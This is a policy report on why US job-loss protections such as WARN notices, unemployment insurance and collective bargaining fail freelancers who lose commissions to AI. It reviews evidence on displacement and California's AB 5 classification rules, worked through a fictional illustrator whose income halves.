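# Protecting independent contractors from AI displacement when there is no employer

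## Why job-loss protections do not reach independent contractors

An independent contractor, commonly called a freelancer, sells work to clients under contracts for services and is not an employee of any of them. Many illustrators, translators and copywriters work this way. When clients start using AI for work they used to commission, freelancers can lose much of their income without losing a job in the legal sense, and most of the laws that cushion job loss do not apply to them. Governments, unions and companies have tried or proposed several substitutes, with very different results.

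A fictional illustrator earned $48,000 last year from twelve commissions of $4,000, each from a different client. This year six of those clients make their pictures with AI instead, so the illustrator earns only $24,000, although no client has dismissed anyone, broken a contract or left a bill unpaid. This report tests each remedy below against this example. The illustrator's original income, about $923 a week, is close to the median of $949 a week for full-time independent contractors in the United States, as reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024). The next section covers how much real freelancers have lost to AI.

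### How many independent contractors there are

About 7.4 percent of US workers were independent contractors in 2023, up from 6.7 percent in 1995, according to *Just Work* (Karoly and Cherney, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND. Between those years, the share fell to 6.3 percent in 1999, rose to 7.4 percent by 2005 and fell to 6.9 percent by 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024).

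Other counts are far higher. *Portable Benefits*, a 2025 white paper by the chair of the US Senate HELP Committee, which is responsible for labor law, puts the figure at "as many as one in three" American workers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Understanding Nontraditional Work Arrangements and the Policy Landscape for Self-Employed Workers* (2023) puts it at about 39 percent.

Most of the gap comes from what each count includes. The 7.4 percent figure, or 11.9 million people, covers only those who were contractors in their sole or main job in July 2023. The American Enterprise Institute counts anyone who does freelance, contract, gig or other self-employed work, even as a sideline to a regular job. Sidelines explain only part of the difference, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics found only 1.9 million people who were contractors in a second job, and adding all of them would bring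 the share to less than 9 percent. Tax records give a figure in between. The OECD's *Benefit Reforms for Inclusive Societies in the United States* cites research in which contractors hired by firms rose from about 10 to 11 percent of paid employment between 2014 and 2018, mostly because of online platforms. Official definitions also differ, with at least seven federal agencies using varying terms for independent workers.

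The narrow count seems more useful for studying AI displacement, meaning the loss of commissions, or of pay per commission, because clients use AI in place of the freelancer. It covers people who earn their living mainly from this work and shows where they are most common. Independent contractors made up 28.1 percent of workers in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations, the highest share of any occupational group. In mid-2023, when AI had had less time to affect their work, 80.3 percent of contractors preferred their arrangement and 8.3 percent would have preferred a traditional one.

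### Protections that start from an employer

The four protections that matter most to an employee who loses work to automation are advance notice, severance pay, unemployment insurance and the right to bargain over the change. Each depends on an employer's actions or payroll.

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires businesses with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' written notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, but only when at least 50 full-time workers lose their jobs at a single site. The Department of Labor's *Worker's Guide to Advance Notice of Closings and Layoffs* explains that an employee whose hours fall by more than half in every month of a six-month period can also count as having lost a job. But the same guide lists self-employed consultants and contract workers among the people the act does not protect. Even if the act covered contractors,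 the illustrator would not meet its thresholds, because each of the six clients stopped buying from one supplier and none of them ordered a layoff that would require notice.

The newest state laws on AI and jobs also start with an employer laying off employees. California, New York and Connecticut have all tied AI disclosure to layoff notices, as Giella (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Even for employees, the disclosures have revealed little so far. In the year after New York began requiring them, no employer's notice cited AI.

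California came closest to covering freelancers. An earlier version of its bill, SB 951, counted independent contractors as "workers" if the employer had engaged them for at least six of the previous twelve months, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The law firm Ogletree Deakins described that definition as broader than the one in most layoff-notice laws. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026 instead relies on the state's existing notice act, under which notice goes to the employees affected by a layoff order, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* reports that the new law does not change the coverage thresholds. The earlier version would probably not have helped the illustrator either, because it applied only when a displacement affected 25 or more workers within 30 days, and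 a single $4,000 commission rarely lasts six months.

Severance pay is the weakest of the four protections, even for employees. Federal wage law does not require it, and the Department of Labor's *Severance Pay* describes it as a matter of agreement between employer and employee, usually based on length of employment. A freelancer could in principle negotiate something similar with a regular client. But the illustrator has one commission from each of twelve clients, so there is no length of service to base a payment on and no termination to trigger it.

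Among job-loss protections, exclusion from unemployment insurance costs independent contractors the most. The average recipient in the United States got $464 a week for 15.4 weeks in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026), which comes to roughly $7,100. The program generally does not cover the self-employed, and it depends on three things that freelancers lack.

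One reason unemployment insurance does not reach independent contractors is that employers fund it. They pay a federal tax of 0.6 percent on the first $7,000 of each employee's annual earnings, at most $42 per employee, plus state payroll taxes. The state taxes finance the regular benefits and raised an estimated $43.7 billion in fiscal 2025. A client who buys a drawing from an independent illustrator pays a fee instead of wages, so nothing goes into the unemployment fund.

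Unemployment insurance also requires a wage record, because states use past earnings to determine both eligibility and benefits. In Alabama, for example, the weekly benefit is one twenty-sixth of a worker's average wages in their two highest-paid quarters, up to $275, according to the Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026). An employee who earned $48,000 evenly over the year would have $12,000 in each quarter, so the formula gives $462, which the cap reduces to $275. The illustrator's clients report no wages, so the same formula gives zero.

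The last is a dismissal. The program pays people who become involuntarily unemployed, and the illustrator is still working, at half the old volume.

A legislature could fix the first two by collecting contributions from freelancers and using tax returns as the earnings record. The lack of a dismissal is harder to fix, as other countries have found. In 2021, 23 of the 36 OECD countries with available information gave the self-employed some access to unemployment benefits, but coverage was often voluntary or on worse terms than employees had. The OECD points out that without an employer to confirm a layoff, an official can hardly tell whether a person's income fell because of outside events or because they stopped trying. Economists call this problem moral hazard, meaning that insurance against a loss can weaken the effort to avoid it.

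Governments in 19 of the 23 countries responded by requiring the business to close, and five required bankruptcy. South Korea, for example, accepted claims based on a fall in turnover of at least 20 percent, but only from people who shut the business down. The illustrator, whose turnover has fallen by 50 percent, would have to give up their six remaining commissions to collect. Italy is an exception. Its benefit for independent contractors does not require them to stop work entirely, although they may claim it only once every three years and must attend training.

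The OECD also raises the possibility of insuring the self-employed only against shocks that hit their whole sector or the whole economy. This seems to suit AI displacement better than a closure rule, because the insurer could look at what had happened to illustrators as a group without having to judge why one of them had a bad year. The insurer would need timely figures on the whole trade's income from commissions, and it would pay nothing to the first people affected if the sector's total had not yet fallen.

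Unlike the other three protections, the right to bargain can help workers before they lose their jobs, by letting them negotiate over when and how an employer may use AI. The U.S. *National Labor Relations Act* gives employees the right to "bargain collectively through representatives of their own choosing" and makes it an unfair labor practice for an employer to refuse to bargain with those representatives. The act's definition of "employee" excludes independent contractors. Freelancers may still form an association, but no client has to negotiate with it. Agreeing on prices among themselves is also risky. The law firm McCarter & English warns that contractors who act together to raise their pay may be liable under antitrust law.

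### Three ways to lose freelance income

Proposals to protect freelancers often fail to distinguish between losses that need different remedies. Suppose one of the illustrator's clients receives a finished drawing but does not pay the $4,000 owed under the contract. The difficulty is collecting the money at a cost that makes sense for a sum of that size. Faster payment rules and penalties for late payers can help.

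If a client cancels a project halfway through because an AI image will do, the contract determines what the client owes. It may require a cancellation fee or a notice period, and a statute could impose such terms where the parties have not agreed on any.

The example is neither of these. Six clients who commissioned work from the illustrator last year did not commission any this year. Because they signed no agreement to do so, they owe the illustrator nothing, and they may not even have mentioned their decision. AI displacement mostly takes this form. It can also mean a lower fee for the next commission, which is equally lawful because a client who has promised nothing may offer any price. Copyright claims over training data do not cover these losses, because they seek payment for the use of past works, not for commissions that were never made.

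An employer that replaces an employee with AI must end the employee's contract, and the law can make that termination trigger notice, benefits and bargaining duties. Freelancers often have no ongoing contract to terminate, so clients can simply stop commissioning work from them. A remedy for the lost commissions therefore has to use another trigger, such as a fall in income over a year, or apply earlier by setting the terms on which clients may use AI.

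### The remedies and six questions to ask of them

Karoly and Cherney describe an alternative to sorting workers into employees and contractors. Policymakers would decide separately for each protection which workers should have it, and work out what extending it would cost and who would gain or lose. Most of the remedies examined below take roughly this approach to a particular protection. Portable benefits are accounts in the worker's own name that several clients can pay into. Germany runs a social insurance fund for artists and writers, with a levy on the businesses that buy their work. New York and other places have passed laws on freelancers' contracts and payment, and some governments have paid income support directly to people without an employer. Sector-wide bargaining over minimum terms takes place through the Hollywood unions and through collective agreements for self-employed people.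 Reclassification, by contrast, keeps the line between employees and contractors but treats more people as employees.

The same six questions apply to each.

1. Does it cover a person with many clients? Some schemes assume one dominant client or platform. The illustrator depends on nobody for more than a twelfth of last year's income.

2. What event triggers it? An unpaid invoice, a cancelled contract, an illness and a fall in income are all possible triggers, and only the last of them describes what happened to the illustrator.

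3. How much of the loss does it replace? The measure is the missing $24,000. A scheme that paid the illustrator $6,000 would replace a quarter of it. Health cover or a pension contribution can be worth having and still replace none of it.

4. Who pays? The candidates are freelancers, their clients, AI companies and taxpayers. If freelancers pay, the scheme may amount to saving out of an income that is already shrinking.

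5. Is it enforced? A right that the illustrator can use only by suing over $4,000 is worth less than one that a public agency or a union will pursue.

6. Does it make human work dearer relative to AI? If clients had to add, say, 10 percent to every freelancer's fee, the illustrator's $4,000 drawing would cost them $4,400, while the price of an AI image would stay the same. Some clients who were undecided would then switch. A charge on AI images as well, or payment out of general taxation, would avoid that effect.

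## How much freelance income has been lost to AI

Official employment figures count people in work, so a freelancer who has lost half their commissions still counts as fully self-employed. Estimates of lost freelance income come from online marketplace records and surveys by professional associations, and they differ a good deal. Two studies that followed individual freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace for short-term contract work, found that those in the trades most exposed to AI lost between 2 and 10 percent of their contracts on average. In recent British surveys, about half of illustrators and photographers report having lost work to AI, and some put the loss at £10,000 a year or more.

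### Separating AI from other causes

Freelancers lose work for many reasons, so comparing their income before and after ChatGPT came out doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Economists usually estimate that effect with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare how work changed after an AI tool came out in two trades, one where AI can do much of the work and one it barely affects. Suppose copy editors averaged ten contracts a month before ChatGPT and eight afterwards, while video editors went from ten to nine. Whatever reduced the video editors' work by one contract, such as a weak economy, presumably did the same to the copy editors. The method therefore attributes only one of the copy editors' two lost contracts to AI, or 10 percent of their original ten.

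The calculation assumes that the two trades would have moved in parallel without AI. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can check whether the trades moved together before AI. The estimate can also be too low if AI takes work from video editors, because the subtraction hides that loss. The same happens if displaced copy editors move into video editing and spread the available work over more people.

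Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou made one of the earliest such comparisons in 2024, described in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* They used Upwork records from around the releases of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney in early 2022 and ChatGPT that November. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who did copyediting, proofreading and other text-heavy work won about 2 percent fewer new contracts a month than those in less affected occupations, and earned about 5 percent less. Freelancers in occupations affected by the image generators saw declines of the same size. For the example illustrator, losing 5 percent of last year's $48,000 would mean losing $2,400, a little over half of one commission.

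Within the same occupation, freelancers with the best client feedback and contract histories lost more contracts and earnings than others. Hui and his co-authors suggest that AI may let weaker freelancers produce work close to that of the best, so clients see less reason to pay a premium. Their data end six to eight months after each release, when the losses were still growing.

Other early researchers measured demand for work and found much larger falls. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* that there were 21 percent fewer posts for jobs prone to automation after ChatGPT was released, and 17 percent fewer for image creation after the image generators were. Teutloff and co-authors found that demand for skills that AI can replace fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for some other skills grew. These results do not necessarily contradict the 2 percent figure, because many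 posts never lead to a hire, and when freelancers leave a trade, those who stay share the remaining work. All of this early research covers the first public versions of the tools, so more recent evidence is more useful for judging remedies today.

### Skills count for less and price for more

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed recent estimate. It follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. All of them started at least one contract in 2022, so they were active around the time ChatGPT appeared.

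Siddiq and Zhang gave each trade an exposure score rather than sorting trades into two groups. The score is the share of a trade's tasks that someone using a language model could do in half the time or less without loss of quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most exposed trades won about 7.0 percent fewer contracts than they would have if their trade had followed the same trend as an unexposed one. The gap was 9.6 percent in the last four quarters of the data, which extend more than three years past the release.

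The paper is mainly about how clients choose among freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang divided each profile into four parts: how freelancers describe themselves, their education and job history, their reputation on Upwork, and their hourly rate. For each quarter, they built a statistical model that predicted a freelancer's contracts from the profile. They then ran it with every combination of the four parts, 16 in all, and measured how much each part added to the prediction on average.

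In the most exposed trades, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation to predicted demand fell by about 7.8 percent relative to unexposed trades, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent. Some of the fall occurs because the four contributions add up to predicted demand, so at least one of them has to drop when it does. This does not explain why the fall spread almost evenly over the three parts that describe skill, or why the contribution of price rose.

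A high price could matter more because clients have started to read it as a sign of quality, so Siddiq and Zhang checked which freelancers clients moved towards. Freelancers with strong profiles had won more contracts than those with weak ones, but in exposed trades this lead narrowed by an extra 6.2 percent over the whole period, and by 10.3 percent in the last year of data. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers. This shift was too small to be statistically reliable over the whole period, but it reached 7.9 percent in the last year. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditization, meaning that clients increasingly treat freelancers' work as interchangeable. Freelancers in these trades who try to keep their fees by getting better at the job may find that clients no longer pay much more for better work.

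The 7 percent figure probably understates the damage. Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles in March 2026, so anyone who had closed their account by then is missing, and people who gave up freelancing may be among the worst affected. They also counted contracts rather than income, so a translator who kept every client by halving their rates would show no loss.

The study is strong evidence about translators and writers but much weaker evidence about illustrators and other people who make pictures, because its exposure scores cover language models, not image generators. Photography therefore counts as almost unaffected, although more than half of the British photographers in a survey described below had lost work to AI. If image generators did take work from photographers, those losses are counted in the comparison group, which makes the estimated effect on everyone else smaller.

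### What clients still post, and what they offer to pay

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026) studies the clients' side of the same marketplace. Three of the six authors work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and three at Upwork. OpenAI ran several of the analyses of Upwork's data. Both companies have a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI changes freelance work more than it removes it. The paper is still valuable because few outsiders can see this much of Upwork's data.

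Chin and colleagues compared what people use ChatGPT for with the jobs clients post on Upwork. They reported each trade's share of posts in the first half of 2026 and its change from a year earlier, so readers can calculate how fast particular trades grew or shrank relative to the whole marketplace.

| Trade | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
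| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Data entry and transcription | 1.39% | 1.09% | −22% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Customer service and tech support | 1.12% | 1.23% | +10% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Content writers lost almost a third of their share in one year and illustrators about a ninth, while video editors and animators gained. Data entry shows how quickly such patterns change, since Hui and his co-authors had expected the early AI tools to have little or no effect on it.

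The table gives shares, and a trade can keep its share of a shrinking market. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall, which implies that total posts fell too. The paper does not give the size of that overall fall, so the table cannot show how many illustration jobs disappeared.

Replacement by ChatGPT explains much of the pattern but not all of it. In 43 of the 63 trades that Chin and colleagues could match, the share of posts changed as simple substitution would predict, falling where people used ChatGPT heavily for that kind of work and rising where they did not. Six trades gained share despite heavy use of ChatGPT. The other 14 lost share although people used ChatGPT relatively little for them, so something else must have driven at least some of those declines.

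The paper's most encouraging figures are for job posts that ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving AI output. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher than those of other posts in the same line of work and the same month. The hourly rates that clients offered were only about 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. Clients were buying bigger projects at nearly the same hourly rate. The budgets are what clients offered, not what they paid, and Chin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, not causal.

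"Rebundling" in the title refers to how these projects combine tasks. AI-related posts contained slightly more distinct tasks than other posts (3.35 on average, against 3.19), and the combinations were more unusual. Pairs of tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI made up 8.4 percent of the pairs in AI-related posts and 2.4 percent in the rest. For example, a client might want AI-generated video, editing and motion graphics from one person. This suits freelancers who have several skills, or the time to learn them, more than someone who only draws.

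### What illustrators and photographers report

Marketplace data leave out most commissions from publishers, magazines and advertising agencies, which often hire illustrators directly or through agents. The best evidence available for that part of the market is a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, a British professional body. Of the 549 respondents, 46 percent had lost work because a client chose to use AI, according to *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026), an article on a Brazilian comics website.

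The Beijing newspaper 新京报 reported a figure of 32 percent for 2025 in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). Among respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in the past twelve months, four in ten at least £5,000, and nearly a quarter £10,000 or more. Over half of all respondents had seen their illustration income fall for any reason, and 22 percent of those, or somewhat more than one in ten of all respondents, had lost more than half of it. The example illustrator, whose income fell by exactly half, is therefore a severe but not exceptional case.

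In its report, the association also warned against blaming AI for all of this. Illustrators were already dealing with a weak economy and a long squeeze on creative budgets.

The way the Association of Illustrators gathered the answers could have affected the numbers. It used an open link, and its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, asked people to share the survey with illustrators, agents, educators and graduates. The invitation also told them that the results would support campaigning and talks with government. It asked for replies from people whom AI had not affected, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes on the survey.

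A self-selected survey of this kind can badly overstate a problem even if everyone answers truthfully. Suppose 2,000 of a country's 10,000 illustrators, or 20 percent, have lost work to AI. If 9 percent of those 2,000 answer a survey, but only 3 percent of the other 8,000 do, 180 replies will come from people who lost work and 240 from people who did not. The share of respondents who lost work would then be 43 percent, more than double the true share among all illustrators.

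Such a survey can show that illustrators are losing work to AI and what those losses look like. About 250 people told the association they had lost work to AI, which is a lot whatever the share among all illustrators. The rise from 32 to 46 percent is also informative if similar people answered in both years. That is uncertain, because the association also drew on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people. If the 32 percent comes from that larger pool, a different mix of respondents could explain part of the increase.

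Earlier surveys also found losses. In a 2024 survey of 787 members of the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, a third of the translators and a quarter of the illustrators said they had already lost work to AI, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. AI affects novelists less directly. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39 percent said AI had already cut their income, for instance because they had lost other work that supports their fiction.

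The Association of Photographers, another British body, surveyed its roughly 3,000 members and received about 600 replies. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), 58 percent of respondents said they had lost work to AI, up from 30 percent in September 2024. Yet the same respondents reported that their income had risen by 10 percent in a year, even though their commissions had fallen. Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* gives the average reported loss as £35,000 a year (about $48,000), as much as the example illustrator's entire income last year.

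These numbers may be compatible. A few photographers who lost large advertising jobs could pull the average up, others could have raised their fees, and people who had left the profession would no longer be members. But the numbers show that "lost work to AI" and "earns less than last year" are different claims, so a remedy would reach different people depending on which one it pays out for.

### How the remaining work changes

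Counting lost commissions also misses how the remaining ones have changed. In the illustrators' survey, 62 percent of respondents had received AI-generated images in a client's brief or mood board, a collection of pictures showing the style the client wants. Clients had asked 36 percent to copy, alter or redraw an AI image, and had pressed 31 percent to accept lower fees and 27 percent to deliver faster.

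A commission to redraw an AI image counts as one contract, like any other. But the client has already settled the composition and often the style, and may expect to pay only for the finishing. If a client of the example illustrator offered $1,500 to repair an AI picture instead of the usual $4,000 for a drawing, the number of commissions would stay the same but the income from that client would drop by 62.5 percent. The published survey figures do not show what illustrators earn for such repairs. Upwork's own earlier research, which Chin and colleagues cite, found that small, single-task AI jobs were becoming more common and less lucrative. It also found growing demand for more complex services, including supervising and correcting AI output, so some repair work may pay better.

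Jiang (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists and found that clients were pressuring them to use AI while job opportunities shrank. An artist who refuses may lose the job to someone who uses it. Using AI can speed up the work, but clients know this and may expect a lower price or a shorter deadline.

Artists are also changing what they make. In interviews for Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work*, some creative professionals described checking their ideas against AI output and starting again if the AI had come up with the same thing. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found something similar on Pixiv, an illustration-sharing website. Illustrators who drew characters from series that AI images had flooded, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than others did. Those with greater exposure to AI also avoided the tags that AI images favored and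 drew from a wider range of series, which looks like an attempt to spread the risk. The study measured uploads, not income, so it cannot show how their earnings changed, but it does suggest that artists spend unpaid time and effort avoiding AI.

### The case that AI is reorganizing creative work

Some researchers see much less damage over the same period. Makridis, a researcher at the polling company Gallup, concludes that "early data do not show a collapse in artistic work" and that creative industries are reorganizing around a new technology. Makridis's *Creative work in the age of generative AI* argues that artists' tasks are changing more than their jobs are disappearing. Adobe, which sells AI image tools to designers, found that demand for dedicated creative roles rose in US job postings. The growth of video work on Upwork and the photographers' rise in income also fit this view.

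New technology often creates work that nobody predicted, and clients who save money on a drawing may spend it on an animation. If AI were wiping out creative work as a whole, the loss should show up in broad employment data by now, and it does not seem to.

But broad data are a poor measure of what happens to freelancers. Job postings mostly advertise salaried positions, so they may show that a company hired one designer to produce images with AI but not that it stopped commissioning ten illustrators. A survey that asks about occupation would also record no change for an illustrator who lost commissions but still works as an illustrator. Makridis also acknowledges that artists may have to work more hours before their pay adjusts, which would lower hourly earnings for those paid by the piece.

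A gain for one freelancer does not make up for another's loss, either. Chin and colleagues cite research by Yiu and co-authors, who found that freelancers in exposed trades moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts, but that skills specific to one field could hold them back. For example, a watercolor illustrator cannot become a motion-graphics designer within a month. On balance, the evidence suggests that demand for creative work is holding up overall but that particular trades are losing a lot of it. The remedies in the rest of this report matter for people in those trades, whatever happens to total demand.

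### Tracing a lost commission to AI

Nearly all of the evidence above concerns averages, but a person claiming compensation would have to prove their own case. In the example, six of the illustrator's clients are known to have switched to AI, but real clients who stop calling seldom explain why. If admitting to the switch would cost them money, for instance through a levy or a claim, they would have a reason to give some other explanation.

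Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* shows how hard it can be to separate AI's effect on illustrators' income from other causes. One illustrator it interviewed got around £450 for a cover fifteen years ago and is now sometimes offered £350, before agency fees. Another, Willa Gebbie, mentioned smaller budgets, agencies losing contracts, publications closing and magazines moving to quick social media content. AI may have contributed to any of these, but several began before image generators existed.

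Even when a picture is plainly AI-generated, an illustrator may not have lost a commission, because the client might otherwise have bought a cheap stock image or used no picture.

Ordinary client turnover also makes it hard to tell which losses AI caused. Suppose a freelancer normally loses three clients a year for reasons unrelated to AI, and this year loses one more because of AI. Each of the four departures has only a one in four chance of being the one AI caused. A court or insurance fund that required proof that AI was more likely than not the cause would reject all four claims, even though AI did cause one of the losses. The same loss would be fairly easy to measure across a whole trade, because freelancers who used to lose three clients a year would now be losing four.

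This favors triggers that do not depend on the cause of each loss, such as a fall in a person's income or, as in the OECD's idea, a shock to a whole sector. The boundaries of a trade-wide trigger would need to be drawn carefully. A single index for all creative work might have shown little change in the past year, because growth in video would have masked the decline in writing and illustration. Losses also vary within a trade. Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalized group, 60 percent had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of other illustrators.

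A trigger that compares each year's income with the year before can miss losses this slow. If a freelancer's income fell by 10 percent every year, a scheme that required a 20 percent drop in a single year would never pay, even though an income of $48,000 would shrink to about $28,300 after five years. Comparing income with a fixed earlier period would catch that decline, but the scheme would also have to account for people who chose to work less, fell ill or moved into another trade.

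## California's AB 5 and the lawsuits over who is an employee

Treating more freelancers as employees would bring them under existing job-loss laws, without a new fund or trigger. California has taken this approach further than any other state. Its law AB 5, in force since January 2020, made it much harder for businesses to hire people as independent contractors. But by that September, the legislature had exempted writers, translators and illustrators, who are now among the people losing commissions to AI.

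### The Dynamex ruling

AB 5 grew out of a lawsuit by two delivery drivers. They accused Dynamex Operations West, a delivery company, of misclassifying its drivers as contractors when they were legally employees, according to Justia's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*.

Since 1989, California's courts and agencies had settled disputes over who was an employee with the Borello test, which depends mainly on how much control a business has over the work (*The Impact of Californias AB5 on Marginalized Communities*, 2025). *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification* (Palagashvili, Suarez and colleagues, 2024) counts 14 factors in the test. The business and the worker can often each point to several in their favor, so the result is hard to predict.

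In April 2018 the California Supreme Court adopted a stricter rule, the ABC test, for the state's regulations on minimum wages and working hours. The test presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring business proves all three of these conditions:

- A. The worker is free from the business's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- B. The work is outside the usual course of the business.
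- C. The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

The wage regulations cover anyone a business will "suffer or permit" to work. Dynamex objected that a literal reading of this phrase would make an independent plumber the employee of a company that hired them for an occasional job. The court agreed that such a plumber is a contractor, and read the phrase as covering people who can reasonably be seen as working in the hiring company's own business.

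The court gave three reasons for protecting so many people. Workers have less bargaining power than businesses and may accept very low pay because they need the income. Companies that obey the law need protection from competitors that undercut them by breaking it. The public often bears the cost when pay is too low to live on. All three reasons concern the terms on which people work, not whether anyone will keep hiring them.

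### AB 5 and the limit of 35 submissions

AB 5, which the legislature passed in September 2019, extended the ABC test to all of the state's Labor Code and Unemployment Insurance Code. The later amending bill, reproduced in Littler's *AB 2257 in Legislative Format* (2020), keeps that scope. A freelancer whose clients failed the test would therefore gain access to unemployment benefits as well as the minimum wage. The law exempted 57 industries and occupations, including doctors, lawyers and architects, and left them under the Borello test.

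AB 5 exempted freelance writers, editors, newspaper cartoonists and photographers from the ABC test only if they made no more than 35 submissions a year to a client, as Mondaq explains. A weekly columnist would pass that limit in early September. Lorena Gonzalez, the assemblywoman behind the bill, first set the limit at 26 and raised it after a backlash. Reason's *California's Gig Economy Is Under Attack* quotes her admission that such numbers are "a little bit arbitrary". Translators and illustrators had no exemption of their own.

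For publishers, the condition about the usual course of business was nearly impossible to meet, because a freelancer who writes an article for a magazine is doing the magazine's usual business. The magazine could hire the writer as an employee, stay under the limit or find a writer in another state. Clients could easily avoid the law by choosing the last option, since a writer in Oregon can email the same article as a writer in California. Vox Media, a digital publisher, cut 200 freelancers and cited the law, according to a December 2019 New York Times report that Palagashvili and colleagues cite. The Los Angeles Times also reported losses among fine artists, musicians and singers.

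The American Society of Journalists and Authors, a writers' association, joined press photographers in a federal lawsuit against AB 5. They argued that the law's limit on freelance journalists violated free speech and equal protection, because freelance marketing writers faced no such limit. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2021, holding that the law regulated employment, not speech, and that the legislature could treat occupations differently. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

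By then the legislature had repealed the limit through AB 2257, enacted in September 2020. The law also added translators, illustrators, copy editors and others to the exempt occupations, bringing the total to 109. It required a written contract, among other conditions. A photographer, for example, must not be replacing an employee who did the same work at the same volume, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) explains.

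In November 2020, California voters passed Proposition 22, which exempted app-based drivers and couriers from AB 5 and set separate rules for them. A union and several drivers challenged the measure, arguing that the state constitution gave only the legislature power over workers' compensation, one of the protections at stake. The California Supreme Court rejected that argument in July 2024 and upheld the measure. AB 5 still applies to contractors at home-service companies and at delivery companies such as FedEx and Amazon, but it does not cover many app couriers, whose work resembles that of the drivers in the Dynamex case.

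### Which of the illustrator's clients would be employers

The tests apply to each working relationship separately, so one person can be an employee of one client and a contractor for another. Suppose the example illustrator lives in California and had twelve clients last year: two magazines, a book publisher, a greeting-card company and eight businesses that sell neither pictures nor publications, such as a brewery, a dental practice and a software firm.

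Under the ABC test alone, all twelve clients could probably show that the illustrator works free from their control. They choose the subject and deadline and may ask for changes, but the illustrator decides when and how to draw. They could also show that the illustrator runs an independent trade, since someone with twelve clients offers the work to the public.

The illustrator's clients differ on the condition about the usual course of business. A brewery sells beer, so the illustrator who draws its label is in much the same position as the plumber. The magazines, the publisher and the card company sell products that contain pictures, so they would probably fail this condition. Only those four of the twelve clients would then be employers, and the illustrator's wage record would show $16,000, a third of their actual earnings.

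Even those four clients can usually avoid this result today. Under California Labor Code's *Section 2778* (2024), the Borello test replaces the ABC test if the client proves that a freelancer meets six general conditions:

- has a separate place of business, which can be a home
- holds any license the work requires
- can negotiate rates
- sets their own hours, apart from deadlines and reasonable business hours
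- does the same kind of work for other clients, or offers to
- regularly uses independent judgment

For illustrators, the section also requires a written contract that specifies the fee, the intellectual property rights and when the client must pay. The illustrator must not directly replace an employee who did the same work at the same volume, must not work mainly at the client's premises, and must be free to work for others. An illustrator with a home studio and twelve clients meets these conditions and would almost certainly also count as a contractor under Borello. A magazine that commissioned a drawing without a written contract would lose this exemption, but it might still rely on the separate exemptions for graphic design or fine art, which do not require one.

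Under the federal economic reality test, the illustrator would be an independent contractor for all twelve clients. The test is whether a worker depends economically on the hiring business or is in business for himself or herself. Control over the work and the chance to make a profit or loss matter most. The illustrator picks projects, negotiates fees, pays for equipment and can earn more by finding better clients. The drawings are closely tied into the magazines' product, which might point towards employment, but control and the chance of profit would generally outweigh that.

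The illustrator would not become an employee of the six remaining clients just because each now provides a sixth of the illustrator's income instead of a twelfth. Attorneys at the firm Michael Best, quoted in WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026), stress that how much workers earn and whether they have other income do not determine whether they are economically dependent. The same would be true if the illustrator had lost eleven of the twelve clients to AI.

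### What unemployment insurance would pay

Suppose instead that all twelve clients were employers and each had reported $4,000 in wages. Under California's long-standing formula, the weekly benefit at this income is about one twenty-sixth of wages in the best quarter, up to $450. Commissions spread evenly over last year, as in the Alabama example, would give $462, so the illustrator would qualify for the $450 maximum. A year's benefits cannot exceed 26 times the weekly amount.

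However, the illustrator still earns $24,000 this year. California ignores the first $25 or 25 percent of part-time earnings, whichever is more, and subtracts the rest from the weekly benefit. The total benefits therefore depend on how the remaining work is spread across the year.

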